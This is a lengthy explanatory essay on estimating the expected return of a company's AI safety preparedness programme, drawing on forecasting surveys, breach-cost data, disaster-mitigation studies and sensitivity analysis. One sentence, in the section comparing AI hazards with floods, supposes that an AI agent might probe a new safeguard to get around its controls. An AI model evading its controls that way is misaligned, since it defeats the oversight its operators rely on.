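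Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when a few extreme losses dominate, and they recommend modelling those losses separately. They also favour scenarios based on attacks that have happened before, which they defend for a forecast of the next 12 months, but that defence is weaker for a five-year programme. I would trust such a model more for comparing two safeguards than for setting the weight on company-threatening scenarios, because errors that affect both safeguards equally would not change their ranking.

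### Insurers and other industries

An insurance premium reflects the insurer's estimate of the probability of a claim. If an insurer charges $1 million a year for a policy that pays either $50 million or nothing, it would break even at a 2 per cent annual chance of a claim. Its own estimate is probably lower, since the premium also has to cover expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. But because the payout is capped at $50 million, the premium is almost useless for estimating the chance of a $10 billion loss.

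Insurers can check some estimates, such as those from flood models, against historical records, but Jackson and colleagues note that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes that have never happened. Even where records exist, they can go out of date quickly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, so an analyst still using the 2022 figure in 2025 would have been too low by about half.

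Safety standards from other industries are even harder to apply to AI. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 years of continuous flight. Using this limit as the rate of company-threatening incidents would give a five-year weight of 0.004 per cent and a return of −31 per cent. But the rule is a requirement for aircraft, whose failures engineers can largely list in advance. An AI company has no such list and hasn't shown that it meets the standard.

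### Experts and forecasting panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament from June to October 2022 on the risks facing humanity. It brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reported that the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

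Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median domain expert put the chance by 2100 at 12 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 2 per cent. By 2030, the figures were 0.35 and 0.01 per cent, a 35-fold difference. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others.

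Later results weaken the case for trusting the superforecasters over the experts because of their record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters especially, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. However, predicting AI test scores is a different skill from predicting catastrophes, so this doesn't show that the experts are right about catastrophes.

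The experts may also have been an unusual group. About 42 per cent had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 9 per cent of superforecasters. The wording of a question can also affect estimates. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was about six orders of magnitude lower when people answered in odds instead of percentages. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought this effect was probably smaller among tournament participants. An analyst asking advisers about a 0.5 per cent scenario should probably ask for both odds and a percentage.

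A follow-up in 2023 brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the sceptical group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12 per cent and the concerned group at 20 per cent. The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the gap doesn't represent experts in general, but it shows how far apart informed people can remain after talking at length.

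In its newest survey, from May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about two scenarios for AI progress. If progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.08 per cent by 2030 and 2 per cent by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1 and 10 per cent. The survey summary gives no superforecaster median for this question, so it doesn't show whether experts still give higher probabilities than superforecasters. For smaller disasters, superforecasters give slightly higher probabilities than experts. The median superforecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62 per cent for the median expert.

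To use the 62 per cent figure, the analyst would first have to convert it to her five-year period. Both groups thought that, if such an event happens, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031, which implies roughly 15 per cent for the experts. A constant rate from mid-2026 to 2050 would give a similar figure, about 18 per cent. She would then have to estimate the chance that her company causes the event. If its share of the risk were 1 per cent, the result would be about 0.15 per cent, but that share is a guess. An event that kills 50 people might also cost the company far less than $3 billion.

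Other panels give much higher numbers. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 85 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of about 15 per cent for an event with as few as 50 deaths. Overlap between the risks could explain part of the difference, and so could the survey's looser definition of a catastrophe, which includes "other harms". A board that is told only that experts put the risk at 10 per cent should ask what they were forecasting.

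Asking one expert also hides much of the uncertainty. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Combining several opinions

Suppose the $12 billion company asks three advisers for the probability of the company-threatening scenario, and they answer 0.01, 0.5 and 5 per cent. The analyst must combine these into one probability, and her method can determine whether the programme appears worthwhile. In the table, any change in this probability is offset by an equal and opposite change in the probability of the "no serious incident" scenario.

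| Pooling rule | Combined weight | Expected avoided loss | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.84% | $50.5m | +153% |
| Median | 0.5% | $23.8m | +19% |
| Geometric mean | 0.29% | $19.6m | −2% |

The arithmetic mean adds the three probabilities and divides by three. If the analyst thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right, this is the probability of the scenario. It also gives the same expected return, 153 per cent, as averaging the returns implied by the advisers' separate answers, which are −30, +19 and +469 per cent. The simulation by Murray and colleagues uses the same principle, since it gives every expert an equal chance of supplying each draw.

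The drawback is that the highest answer dominates the result, so one careless or alarmist adviser could decide it. If the third adviser said 10 per cent instead of 5, the return would jump to 319 per cent, while cutting the first adviser's answer to zero would barely change it.

The median avoids this problem, because the third adviser could say 50 per cent and the return would still be 19 per cent. That makes it a sensible way to report the typical view of a large panel, and the Forecasting Research Institute's headline figures are medians. With three advisers, though, the median is one person's opinion. It also ignores how high the highest estimate is, even though the chance that this adviser is right matters a great deal when the loss is $10 billion.

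The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three probabilities. It treats a move from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent as being as large as one from 0.1 to 1 per cent, which makes sense if advisers tend to be wrong by multiples. But a single very low answer can pull it down sharply. If the first adviser said 0.001 per cent, the return would drop to −17 per cent, and an answer of zero would make the combined weight zero whatever the others said.

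The geometric mean also has the technical flaw that its probabilities may not add up to 100 per cent. Here it gives a 0.29 per cent chance that the scenario happens and a 98.14 per cent chance that it doesn't. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead fixes this and gives the scenario a similar weight, 0.30 per cent. It also means that if all the advisers learn the same new fact and update correctly, the analyst gets the same answer whether she combines their views before or after the update.

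Jackson and colleagues treat the choice of pooling method as an open problem. For an expected return, the arithmetic mean is best justified when the analyst has no reason to trust one adviser over another. If she has a reason, she can use a weighted average. For example, if she gives the third adviser a 10 per cent chance of being right and the others 45 per cent each, the combined probability is 0.73 per cent and the return is 42 per cent. Before settling on those figures, she should ask the advisers why they disagree, because one may have counted only attacks by outsiders while another included failures of the company's own agents.

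## How are the losses, and the share a programme prevents, estimated?

For each row of her table, the analyst needs a loss and an effectiveness as well as a weight. She also needs to know the programme's real cost. Surveys give her decent figures for losses from ordinary data breaches, but she has to extrapolate to estimate losses in the billions. There is hardly any AI data on effectiveness. The nearest evidence comes from floods, earthquakes and pandemics, where people have paid for preparedness for much longer.

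### What an incident costs

It is easier to estimate a loss in parts than as a whole, because different people in the company know different parts. The finance team can price a month without the main product, and the lawyers know what the client contracts say about damages. For the major incident, in which the company's agents damage several clients' systems, the $600 million might break down as follows:

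| Part of the loss | How the company might estimate it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Response and repair | Investigators, overtime and rebuilt systems | $40m |
| Downtime | Five months without the main product, at $30m of profit a month | $150m |
| Liability | Compensation to 40 clients, at $4m each | $160m |
| Fines | Penalties that regulators imposed for similar failures | $50m |
| Lost customers | Clients worth $50m of profit a year leave, and replacing them takes four years | $200m |
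| Total | | $600m |

The largest loss, from clients leaving, is also the least certain. The company knows what a month of downtime costs, but it has never had such an incident and can only guess how many clients would leave. If twice as many left as it assumes, the loss would be $800 million and the programme's expected return would rise from 19 to 37 per cent.

Shares fall because investors expect lower profits, and the table already counts those lost profits, so adding the fall in the company's market value as a sixth part would count the same loss twice. If the shares lost $900 million of value after a similar incident elsewhere, the analyst should not add that to her $600 million, but she should ask what investors expected that she has left out.

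Share prices can also overshoot. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's count. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within weeks but had regained it by early 2025, so that fall would have been a poor measure of the company's loss.

Most of the damage from that outage fell on CrowdStrike's customers, and the published figures come from parties with an interest in them. Delta Air Lines put its loss at about $500 million while seeking compensation from CrowdStrike. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, used a model rather than the companies' accounts to estimate that the largest US companies had lost $5.4 billion. An AI supplier whose agents caused a similar outage would have to estimate how much of its clients' losses it would pay, which depends on the liability limits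 in its contracts and whether a court upholds them.

Data breaches have the best loss data. IBM (2026) puts the average cost of a breach at $4.99 million worldwide, and at about $6 million when the attackers used AI. According to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog, the data come from 602 organisations that had an incident between March 2025 and February 2026, and the US average was $11.5 million. A year earlier, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the worldwide average at $4.44 million. A change of that size affects an expected return far less than a 100-fold disagreement about probabilities does.

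These averages have weaknesses. IBM sells security products, although a research firm, the Ponemon Institute, collects the data. According to databreachcost.pages.dev (2026), an unsigned reference site, the organisations' own staff estimate the amounts, and the 2025 average left out breaches of more than a million records. The meaning of the $6 million figure is also unclear, because IBM's press release applies it to all AI-enabled breaches, while IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) applies it to one type of attack, model inversion, in which an outsider reconstructs training data from a model's answers.

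The analyst's contained incident costs $40 million, eight times as much as IBM's average breach. If she used IBM's average of $4.99 million, the return would drop from 19 to 6 per cent. The higher figure is defensible because one fault in an AI agent can affect many clients at once, whereas most organisations in IBM's survey were victims dealing with their own losses. Still, she should be able to say how many clients she has assumed and what each would claim.

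### Losses too large to have happened yet

Breach surveys are no use for the company-threatening scenario, because no company in them lost $10 billion. The analyst knows that the loss would be between $3 billion, where the scenario starts, and $12 billion, the company's value and therefore the most that shareholders can lose. Her average of $10 billion implies that most incidents in this scenario would nearly destroy the company. If the average were below $6.2 billion, the programme would not pay for itself.

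Economists who study pandemics have a similar problem. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate expected global losses from pandemics at $712 billion a year. Epidemics follow a heavy-tailed distribution. Most are small, but the few enormous ones account for much of the expected loss, so the estimate depends on how large the worst pandemic could be. The three economists cap severity at that of the 1918 flu, using the highest credible estimate of its death toll, 100 million. With the same data on past epidemics, halving the cap lowers the expected loss to $494 billion a year, and removing it raises the loss to about $1.5 trillion.

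They also have to put a price on deaths, which make up 73 per cent of their total. They value a life at $1.3 million, a worldwide average based on how much people pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Their source gives $7.2 million for the United States. A company calculating a private return doesn't have to choose a value, because it counts only the compensation it would pay. Its table can therefore look precise about an incident that kills people while leaving out most of the harm.

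### What the programme costs

The two costs that are easiest to leave out, staff time and delay, need different methods.

The cost of moving an engineer to safety work is the value of what she would otherwise have produced, and her pay is a reasonable minimum estimate. Anthropic reassigned about 150 engineers. Assuming each costs $500,000 a year, six months of their time comes to $37.5 million, even though the company's total payroll has not changed. At the $12 billion company, ten engineers at $400,000 a year would use up its whole $20 million over five years.

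The cost of delay is harder to estimate because it depends on whether sales are lost or only postponed. Suppose a new product would earn the company $50 million a year in profit, and a safety review holds it back for 11 days, the length of OpenAI's training halt in September. If customers buy 11 days later and stay for as long as they otherwise would have, the company loses only the interest on the money. But AI products go out of date quickly. If a rival's model will make the product obsolete on a fixed date, the company loses 11 days of profit, or about $1.5 million. Adding that to the programme's cost would lower the return from 19 to 11 per cent. A four-week delay would eliminate the programme's net value.

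Some pauses happen only after an incident, as OpenAI's did. The analyst counts such a pause as part of the incident's loss if the company would have stopped work anyway, and as a programme cost if it stops only because the programme's rules require it. In the second case, she multiplies the cost of the pause by the chance that it happens. For example, a required pause that costs $5 million in the 20 per cent of futures with a serious incident adds $1 million to the expected cost, and the return falls to 13 per cent. False alarms would add further to the expected cost.

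### Why effectiveness is the hardest input

Analysts can learn something about losses from an incident at another company, but much less about the share of losses a programme prevents, because nobody sees what would have happened with different safeguards.

Test results can overstate the share of losses a programme prevents, because they may measure only one step in preventing them. Suppose a monitoring system catches 90 per cent of the attacks that a company's own staff plant as a test. Real attacks will differ from planted ones, so the system might catch only 60 per cent of real attacks. If staff then act in time in half of the cases it catches, and acting in time prevents 80 per cent of the damage, the system prevents 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 24 per cent of the loss.

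Another approach is to compare companies that have a safeguard with companies that don't. IBM reports that extensive use of AI and automation in security is associated with breach costs $1.93 million lower, a difference equal to 39 per cent of the average breach cost. Part of that difference may be due to better security staff, which companies that can afford extensive automation probably also have. The survey also covers only organisations that had a breach, so it could show that automation makes breaches less costly but not that it makes them rarer, and a preparedness programme is supposed to do both.

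For catastrophic risks from AI, there isn't even a comparison of this kind. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, states that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces hazard, the monthly chance of a catastrophe. Gan, an economist, models a frontier laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. The model uses a figure of 8.3 per cent for the share of all later hazard that a month of safety research removes.

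That figure comes from two judgements by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the chance of losing control of AI at 75 per cent if development proceeds at full speed, and at about 40 per cent if governments cap the risk each company may take. Gan treats the safer case as a 12-month pause in development while safety research continues, and asks how productive that research must be to explain the difference.

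The calculation adds up the monthly hazards and converts the total to a probability in the same way as the incident rates in the previous section. A 75 per cent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40 per cent chance to 0.511. Waiting for a year adds 0.018, which leaves 0.493 for the period after it. Safety research must therefore cut the later hazard to 0.493 ÷ 1.386, or 36 per cent of its original level, in 12 months, which takes a cut of 8.3 per cent a month. If the AI Futures Project had put the safer case at 60 per cent, the same method would have given a much lower monthly cut without any change in the research. Gan states that the inputs are judgements and not estimates.

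Gan's way of handling this ignorance is more useful to a board than the 8.3 per cent figure. Gan considers a regulator who wants to keep the monthly hazard below a fixed ceiling and delay AI development by no more than a year, and calculates the lowest research productivity at which both are possible. Without safety research, the hazard from the most advanced model in the scenario would be about 57 times the ceiling. Even if the laboratory devoted all its computing power to safety, it would need 17.2 of the 30 available months to bring the hazard down to the ceiling, so if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can achieve both aims.

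The $12 billion company can run the same kind of test. Its programme breaks even if every effectiveness figure is 84 per cent of the analyst's estimate. That means 42 per cent instead of 50 for a contained incident, about 34 instead of 40 for a major one, and 17 instead of 20 for one that threatens the company. If the true figures were half her estimates, the return would be −40 per cent. Nobody can reliably tell 17 per cent from 20 for an incident that has never happened, so a return of 19 per cent is weak support for the programme, even if the board accepts all the scenario weights.

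Experts can supply judgements where measurements are missing. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study for RAND. In January and February 2025, 24 US specialists in AI technology and policy assessed 11 types of legal and policy measure over three rounds, and could revise their views after seeing the group's answers. They thought incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, were the most promising types for reducing the chance of a catastrophe. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who may develop AI the least promising.

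This ranking reflects how desirable and feasible the experts thought each measure was, so it doesn't show that voluntary standards prevent more harm than mandatory ones. The experts doubted that the federal government would pass strict rules within five to ten years, so a mandatory audit could be very effective and still score badly. They were not very optimistic about any of the measures, and they became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. They also answered more than a year before the incidents of 2026. An analyst might use the study to decide which measures to examine first, but it doesn't estimate how effective they are.

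### What preparedness has returned in other fields

Disaster researchers report much higher returns than the 19 per cent in the company's table. Their studies differ in how much they observed and how much they calculated:

| Study | Benefits per $1 spent | Observed | Modelled or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Building Sciences | $6 for federal grants, $11 for adopting building codes | What agencies spent on grants | Most of the savings, including those from future disasters |
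| Healy and Malhotra | About $15 | Spending and damage in US counties | How much damage the spending prevented, including in later years |
| Glennerster and colleagues | About $15 | Past epidemics and their costs | The programme and all its benefits |

The National Institute of Building Sciences' *Mitigation Saves* (2019) covers measures such as stronger buildings and flood protection in the United States. It estimates that the $27 billion federal agencies had spent on mitigation grants since 1995 will ultimately save $160 billion, or about $6 for each dollar. The Institute also estimates that adopting up-to-date building codes costs about $1 billion a year and saves $13 billion, while strengthening existing buildings would cost $520 billion and save $2.2 trillion. Ratios of savings to cost range from 2:1 to 13:1 for particular hazards and measures, so even within this field an average is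 a poor guide to a single project.

The savings depend on models of how often disasters will strike and how much damage a stronger building will avoid. Engineers have good evidence for such models, since they can inspect strengthened and unstrengthened buildings after the same storm. Even so, the reported return has changed with the scope of the study. PreventionWeb's *National Institute of Building Sciences issues new report* reports that the original edition found a ratio of 4:1 for grants from the federal emergency agency FEMA, a figure Congress and the media have often repeated. Some funders of earlier editions also had a stake in the answer. The National Institute of Building Sciences lists among them FEMA, which awards such grants, and the International Code Council, which writes building codes.

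Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, relied more on records of past spending and damage. They mainly studied whether voters reward politicians for preparing for disasters, and found that voters reward relief payments but not preparedness. To work out what this costs the public, they also estimated how far preparedness spending reduces later damage, using federal spending records and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties over five presidential election periods, ending in 2004. They concluded that $1 of preparedness avoids about $15 of future damage.

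This is an observational study, so the government's choice of counties could distort the result. Suppose counties tend to receive flood grants after unusually bad floods. Their damage would probably fall over the next few years even if the grants achieved nothing, because exceptional floods rarely come twice in a row. Comparing each county with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences, such as a coastal location, but not this bias. The study could also understate the grants' benefit if officials send money to places where the danger is growing.

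From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief but only $195 million on preparedness, while damage averaged $16.5 billion. Healy and Malhotra calculate that spending another $1 per person on preparedness, or $291 million in total, would leave the public about $4.1 billion better off. But they acknowledge that further spending would probably achieve less, because governments tend to fund the most urgent projects first.

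The pandemic study relies entirely on a model, though the model uses epidemic data going back to 1600. Glennerster and colleagues take the relative frequency of large and small epidemics from the full record, and the overall rate from the most recent 20 years. Together these imply a pandemic as severe as Covid-19 about once in 105 years. They then evaluate a programme that would spend $60 billion at the start and $5 billion a year afterwards on vaccine factories and supplies, enough to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months of a new pandemic.

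The comparison is not with a world that has no vaccines. Without the programme, governments would still build factories once a pandemic had started, as they did for Covid-19, and those vaccines would bring benefits worth $246 billion in present value. With the programme, the benefits would be $785 billion, mainly because the world would reach the 70 per cent target about seven months sooner. The programme therefore gets credit only for the extra $539 billion. It adds $35 billion to costs, which gives a ratio of about 15:1 and a net gain of $504 billion. (Elsewhere the paper gives the extra cost as $27 billion, but only $35 billion matches the net gain.)

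The estimate of effectiveness in this model depends partly on the economists' assumptions that vaccines would prevent half of the harm that remains after other measures, such as better treatments, and that there is an 80 per cent chance of at least one vaccine working. Even so, the programme would be worthwhile unless vaccines prevented less than about 3 per cent of the remaining harm, or pandemics were 20 times rarer than the economists estimate. By contrast, the AI company's programme would stop paying for itself if it were one-sixth less effective.

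Reserve capacity may also fail when people need it. The paper mentions that some reserve vaccine capacity failed during Covid-19, when contamination at one contractor's plant held up supplies. An AI company's preparations could also fail if its response plan names staff who have since left, or if its shutdown procedure was written for software it no longer uses.

Applying the disaster studies' ratios of 6 or 15 to AI would be a mistake. The $12 billion company's entire expected loss is $83 million and its programme costs $20 million, so its ratio could not exceed 4.15 even if the programme removed all risk. The disaster studies also count benefits to everyone, including lives saved, whereas the company counts only its own losses.

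AI hazards also differ from floods and storms. A criminal who uses AI will look for weak points in a new safeguard, and so might an AI agent that is trying to get around its controls, whereas a flood does not adapt to a new levee. Storms strike somewhere every year, so researchers can compare thousands of counties, but only a handful of laboratories train frontier models. A safeguard designed for one AI model may be useless for its successor, while a strengthened building protects people for decades. The finding that still applies to AI is that preparedness can be very cheap compared with the damage when little money has gone into it so far.

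### Diminishing returns

The first dollars of a programme usually do the most good, because a sensible company fixes the most dangerous and easily fixed problems first. Gan's model, for example, assumes that a laboratory that puts 20 times as much of its computing power into safety research learns only 2.74 times as fast, though this figure does not come from measurement.

In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Gordon and Loeb derived their 37 per cent cap on security spending from diminishing returns. They modelled a company's single decision about how much to spend protecting one set of information. A successful attack would cause a fixed loss, and spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. Each extra dollar lowers that chance by less than the one before, and no amount removes the risk completely. They assumed that the company cares only about its expected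 costs, and they set catastrophic losses aside.

They studied two families of curves for how risk falls with spending. In one of them, each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk is left. If *E* is the expected loss without the programme, *z* is the amount spent and *a* measures how well the spending works, the remaining expected loss is *E* × exp(−*az*). The company wants the lowest total of spending and remaining loss:

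Total cost = *z* + *E* × exp(−*az*).

The total is lowest when the last dollar spent avoids exactly one dollar of loss, which happens when *aE* × exp(−*az*) = 1. Solving for *z* gives

Best spending = ln(*aE*) ÷ *a*, and best spending ÷ *E* = ln(*aE*) ÷ (*aE*).

ln(*x*) ÷ *x* is never more than 1 ÷ 2.718, or about 37 per cent. The company should spend little if safeguards work very badly, because the money would be wasted, and also if they work very well, because a small amount removes most of the risk. The best amount reaches 37 per cent of the expected loss only between these extremes. Gordon and Loeb found that it never exceeds that share for either of their two families of curves.

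The $12 billion company's cap, about $30.5 million, is not a target. The analyst estimates that $20 million would avoid $23.8 million of losses, or 28.7 per cent of the total. If returns diminish in the way just described, this is enough to fix *a* and to calculate the results for other budgets:

| Spending | Expected avoided loss | Avoided per extra dollar since the row above | Expected return | Net value |
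|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $12.9m | $1.29 | 29% | $2.9m |
| $20m | $23.8m | $1.09 | 19% | $3.8m |
| $30.5m | $33.4m | $0.92 | 10% | $2.9m |
| $40m | $40.8m | $0.77 | 2% | $0.8m |

On this curve, the best budget is almost exactly $20 million. A board that expanded the programme to the cap because of its 19 per cent return would spend another $10.5 million to avoid only $9.6 million more in losses.

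Gordon and Loeb left open whether optimal spending is at most 37 per cent of the expected loss for every reasonable curve. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* showed that it isn't, by constructing a case that meets their conditions but where optimal spending reaches 50 per cent. Under slightly looser conditions, optimal spending can come close to the whole expected loss.

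For example, suppose returns did not diminish, and every dollar the AI company spent avoided $1.19 of losses until no risk was left. The company should then keep spending until it had removed the full $83 million expected loss, which would take about $70 million, or 84 per cent of that loss. The 37 per cent limit depends on how quickly returns diminish, and nobody has measured that for AI safeguards.

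Some preparedness may even have increasing returns at first. A company that pays for monitoring but has nobody on duty at night may get little benefit until it hires a night shift. The analyst can't see this from the programme's total cost and benefit. She would need to ask the safety team what it would cut with a budget of $15 million and what it would add with $25 million, then estimate the avoided loss for each budget.

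## How much does the result change with the scenario weights?

The programme's 19 per cent return depends on a 0.5 per cent weight for the company-threatening scenario, which the analyst chose with little evidence. At 0.1 per cent, the programme would lose money on average. The board needs to know how quickly the return changes with this weight, and at what weight the programme breaks even.

### Changing one weight

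The analyst can change this weight alone, with the "no serious incident" scenario absorbing the difference as before:

| Weight of company-threatening scenario | Expected avoided loss | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $15.8m | −21% |
| 0.31% | $20.0m | 0% |
| 0.5% | $23.8m | +19% |
| 1% | $33.8m | +69% |
| 2% | $53.8m | +169% |

The return rises in a straight line. The programme avoids $13.8 million of expected losses from contained and major incidents, whatever the weight of the company-threatening scenario. If that scenario happens, the programme avoids 20 per cent of $10 billion, or $2 billion. Each extra tenth of a percentage point therefore adds 0.001 × $2 billion = $2 million to the expected avoided loss. That is a tenth of the programme's cost, so the return rises by 10 percentage points. With the weight *p* written as a fraction,

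Expected return = ($13.8 million + *p* × $2 billion − $20 million) ÷ $20 million = −0.31 + 100*p*.

The analyst might instead take the extra weight from the major scenario, if she decided that some major incidents would be worse than she had thought. The return would then rise by only 8.8 points for each tenth of a percentage point moved, because the estimate already includes some benefit from the programme in those incidents.

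### The break-even probability

The programme breaks even when the company-threatening scenario covers the part of the cost that the other scenarios leave uncovered:

Break-even probability = (programme cost − expected avoided loss in the other scenarios) ÷ (loss × effectiveness)

This is $6.2 million ÷ $2 billion = 0.31 per cent, or about 1 in 320.

Judging whether the chance is above the 0.31 per cent threshold is usually easier than estimating the chance itself, because people who disagree about the number may still agree on whether it is above the threshold. Two of the company's three advisers put the chance at 0.5 and 5 per cent. Both estimates favour the programme, so the analyst doesn't need to settle which is right. She can ask the third adviser why his estimate, 0.01 per cent, is only about a thirtieth of the threshold.

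The question is no easier when the plausible values lie on both sides of the threshold. An adviser who thinks the chance is between 0.1 and 1 per cent still has to decide where in that range it falls. Few people have experience that would help them tell a 1 in 320 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance of something that has never happened. Telling advisers the threshold in advance could also bias them, since anyone who wants the programme would know which answer supports it, so the analyst should collect their estimates before disclosing it.

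### Errors in loss and effectiveness

The formula multiplies weight, loss and effectiveness together, so the same percentage error in any of them has the same effect on the result. At a weight of 0.5 per cent, the return is negative if the programme's effectiveness in the company-threatening scenario is below 12.4 per cent instead of 20, or if the average loss is below $6.2 billion instead of $10 billion. Both thresholds, like the break-even probability, are 38 per cent below the analyst's estimates. The programme would also make a slight loss if all three true values were 15 per cent below her estimates.

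Two directors could therefore agree on the 19 per cent return for very different reasons. One might think the scenario has a 1 per cent chance and the programme would remove a tenth of the loss. The other might think the chance is 0.25 per cent and the programme would remove 40 per cent. The first director has more reason than the second to look for better safeguards.

The break-even probability also depends on the other estimates:

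| Effectiveness in company-threatening scenario | Average loss of $5bn | Average loss of $10bn | Average loss of $12bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.24% | 0.62% | 0.52% |
| 20% | 0.62% | 0.31% | 0.26% |
| 40% | 0.31% | 0.16% | 0.13% |

The threshold is about ten times higher in the top left of the table than in the bottom right. A board that hears only "0.31 per cent" might think it no longer has to rely on a guess, but the threshold depends on guesses too.

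### Changing one input at a time

To find which guesses matter most, an analyst can move each input from a low value to a high one while holding the others at their original values. She then draws a bar for each input, with the longest at the top. Analysts often call this a tornado chart because of its shape. The company's chart might use these values:

| Input | Low and high values | Return at low value | Return at high value |
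|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, company-threatening | 0.1% and 2% | −21% | +169% |
| Effectiveness, company-threatening | 10% and 40% | −6% | +69% |
| Effectiveness, major | 20% and 60% | −8% | +46% |
| Programme cost | $16m and $24m | +49% | −1% |
| Loss, company-threatening | $3bn and $12bn | −16% | +29% |
| Weight, contained | 10% and 25% | +14% | +29% |

The weight of the company-threatening scenario affects the return most, partly because the analyst gave it the widest range. If she had tested it only between 0.4 and 0.6 per cent, the return would have stayed between 9 and 29 per cent, and its bar would have been near the bottom of the chart. An overconfident analyst who tests too narrow a range can therefore make the most uncertain input seem unimportant.

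The chart also leaves out combinations of changes. Raising the weight to 2 per cent adds 150 percentage points to the return, and raising effectiveness in that scenario to 40 per cent adds 50. Making both changes gives a return of 369 per cent, rather than the 219 per cent found by adding the two increases, because weight and effectiveness are multiplied together. The chart doesn't show how likely any of these values are, either.

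### Monte Carlo simulation

A Monte Carlo simulation, like the one Murray and colleagues use to combine experts' estimates, changes all the inputs at once. The analyst decides how likely each value of each input is, and a computer then draws thousands of combinations at random and calculates the average return and how often the return is negative.

She can do a small version by hand. Suppose the weight of the company-threatening scenario is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 per cent, and effectiveness in that scenario is equally likely to be 10 or 30 per cent. The averages are the same as before, 0.5 and 20 per cent. There are four possible returns:

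| | Effectiveness of 10% | Effectiveness of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.1% | −26% | −16% |
| Weight of 0.9% | +14% | +104% |

If the two inputs are independent, all four combinations are equally likely. The average return is still 19 per cent, but the return is negative in two of the four.

The inputs may well be related, though. If AI agents become much more capable, a disaster might become more likely and safeguards might also catch less. In the extreme case, the high weight always comes with the low effectiveness and the low weight with the high effectiveness. The return is then either −16 or +14 per cent, and the average falls to −1 per cent. If the high values always came together instead, the average would be 39 per cent. In general,

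Average of *p* × *e* = average of *p* × average of *e* + covariance of *p* and *e*,

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A simulation that picks each input separately sets the covariance to zero. Running it a million times would give a very precise answer to the wrong question.

Simulations can also miss rare scenarios. Suppose each run of a simulation picks one of the company's four scenarios, using the weights in the original table, and records its return. In 1,000 runs, the company-threatening scenario would occur about five times, and one occurrence more or fewer would change the average return by about 10 percentage points. The standard error of the average would be about 23 points, more than the 19 per cent return. Reducing it to one point would take about 550,000 runs. With only four scenarios,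 the analyst should instead multiply each scenario's return by its weight and add the results.

### Heavy tails

The table uses one average loss, $10 billion, for all company-threatening incidents. That average may be unreliable if AI losses have a heavy tail, as losses from epidemics do. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) illustrates heavy tails by comparing wealth with weight. One billionaire can own more than everyone else in a large crowd combined, while nobody weighs as much as ten average adults.

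The standard example of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. Above some threshold,

Chance that the loss exceeds *x* = (threshold ÷ *x*)^*a*.

The smaller *a* is, the heavier the tail. At *a* = 1.5, a loss is 2.8 times less likely to exceed $20 billion than $10 billion. At *a* = 1.1, it is only 2.1 times less likely. Adding up these chances for every *x* above the threshold gives the average amount by which a loss exceeds it, which is threshold ÷ (*a* − 1). Adding the threshold itself gives the average loss:

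Average loss = *a* ÷ (*a* − 1) × threshold, if *a* is above 1.

At *a* = 1 or below, the sum never stops growing, so there is no finite average. For the company, the threshold is $3 billion and losses can't exceed its $12 billion value. The limit makes a large difference:

| *a* | Average loss as a multiple of the threshold | Average loss with no limit | Average loss with a $12bn limit | Expected return with the limit |
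|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | $6bn | $5.3bn | −5% |
| 1.5 | 3 | $9bn | $6.0bn | −1% |
| 1.1 | 11 | $33bn | $6.9bn | +3% |
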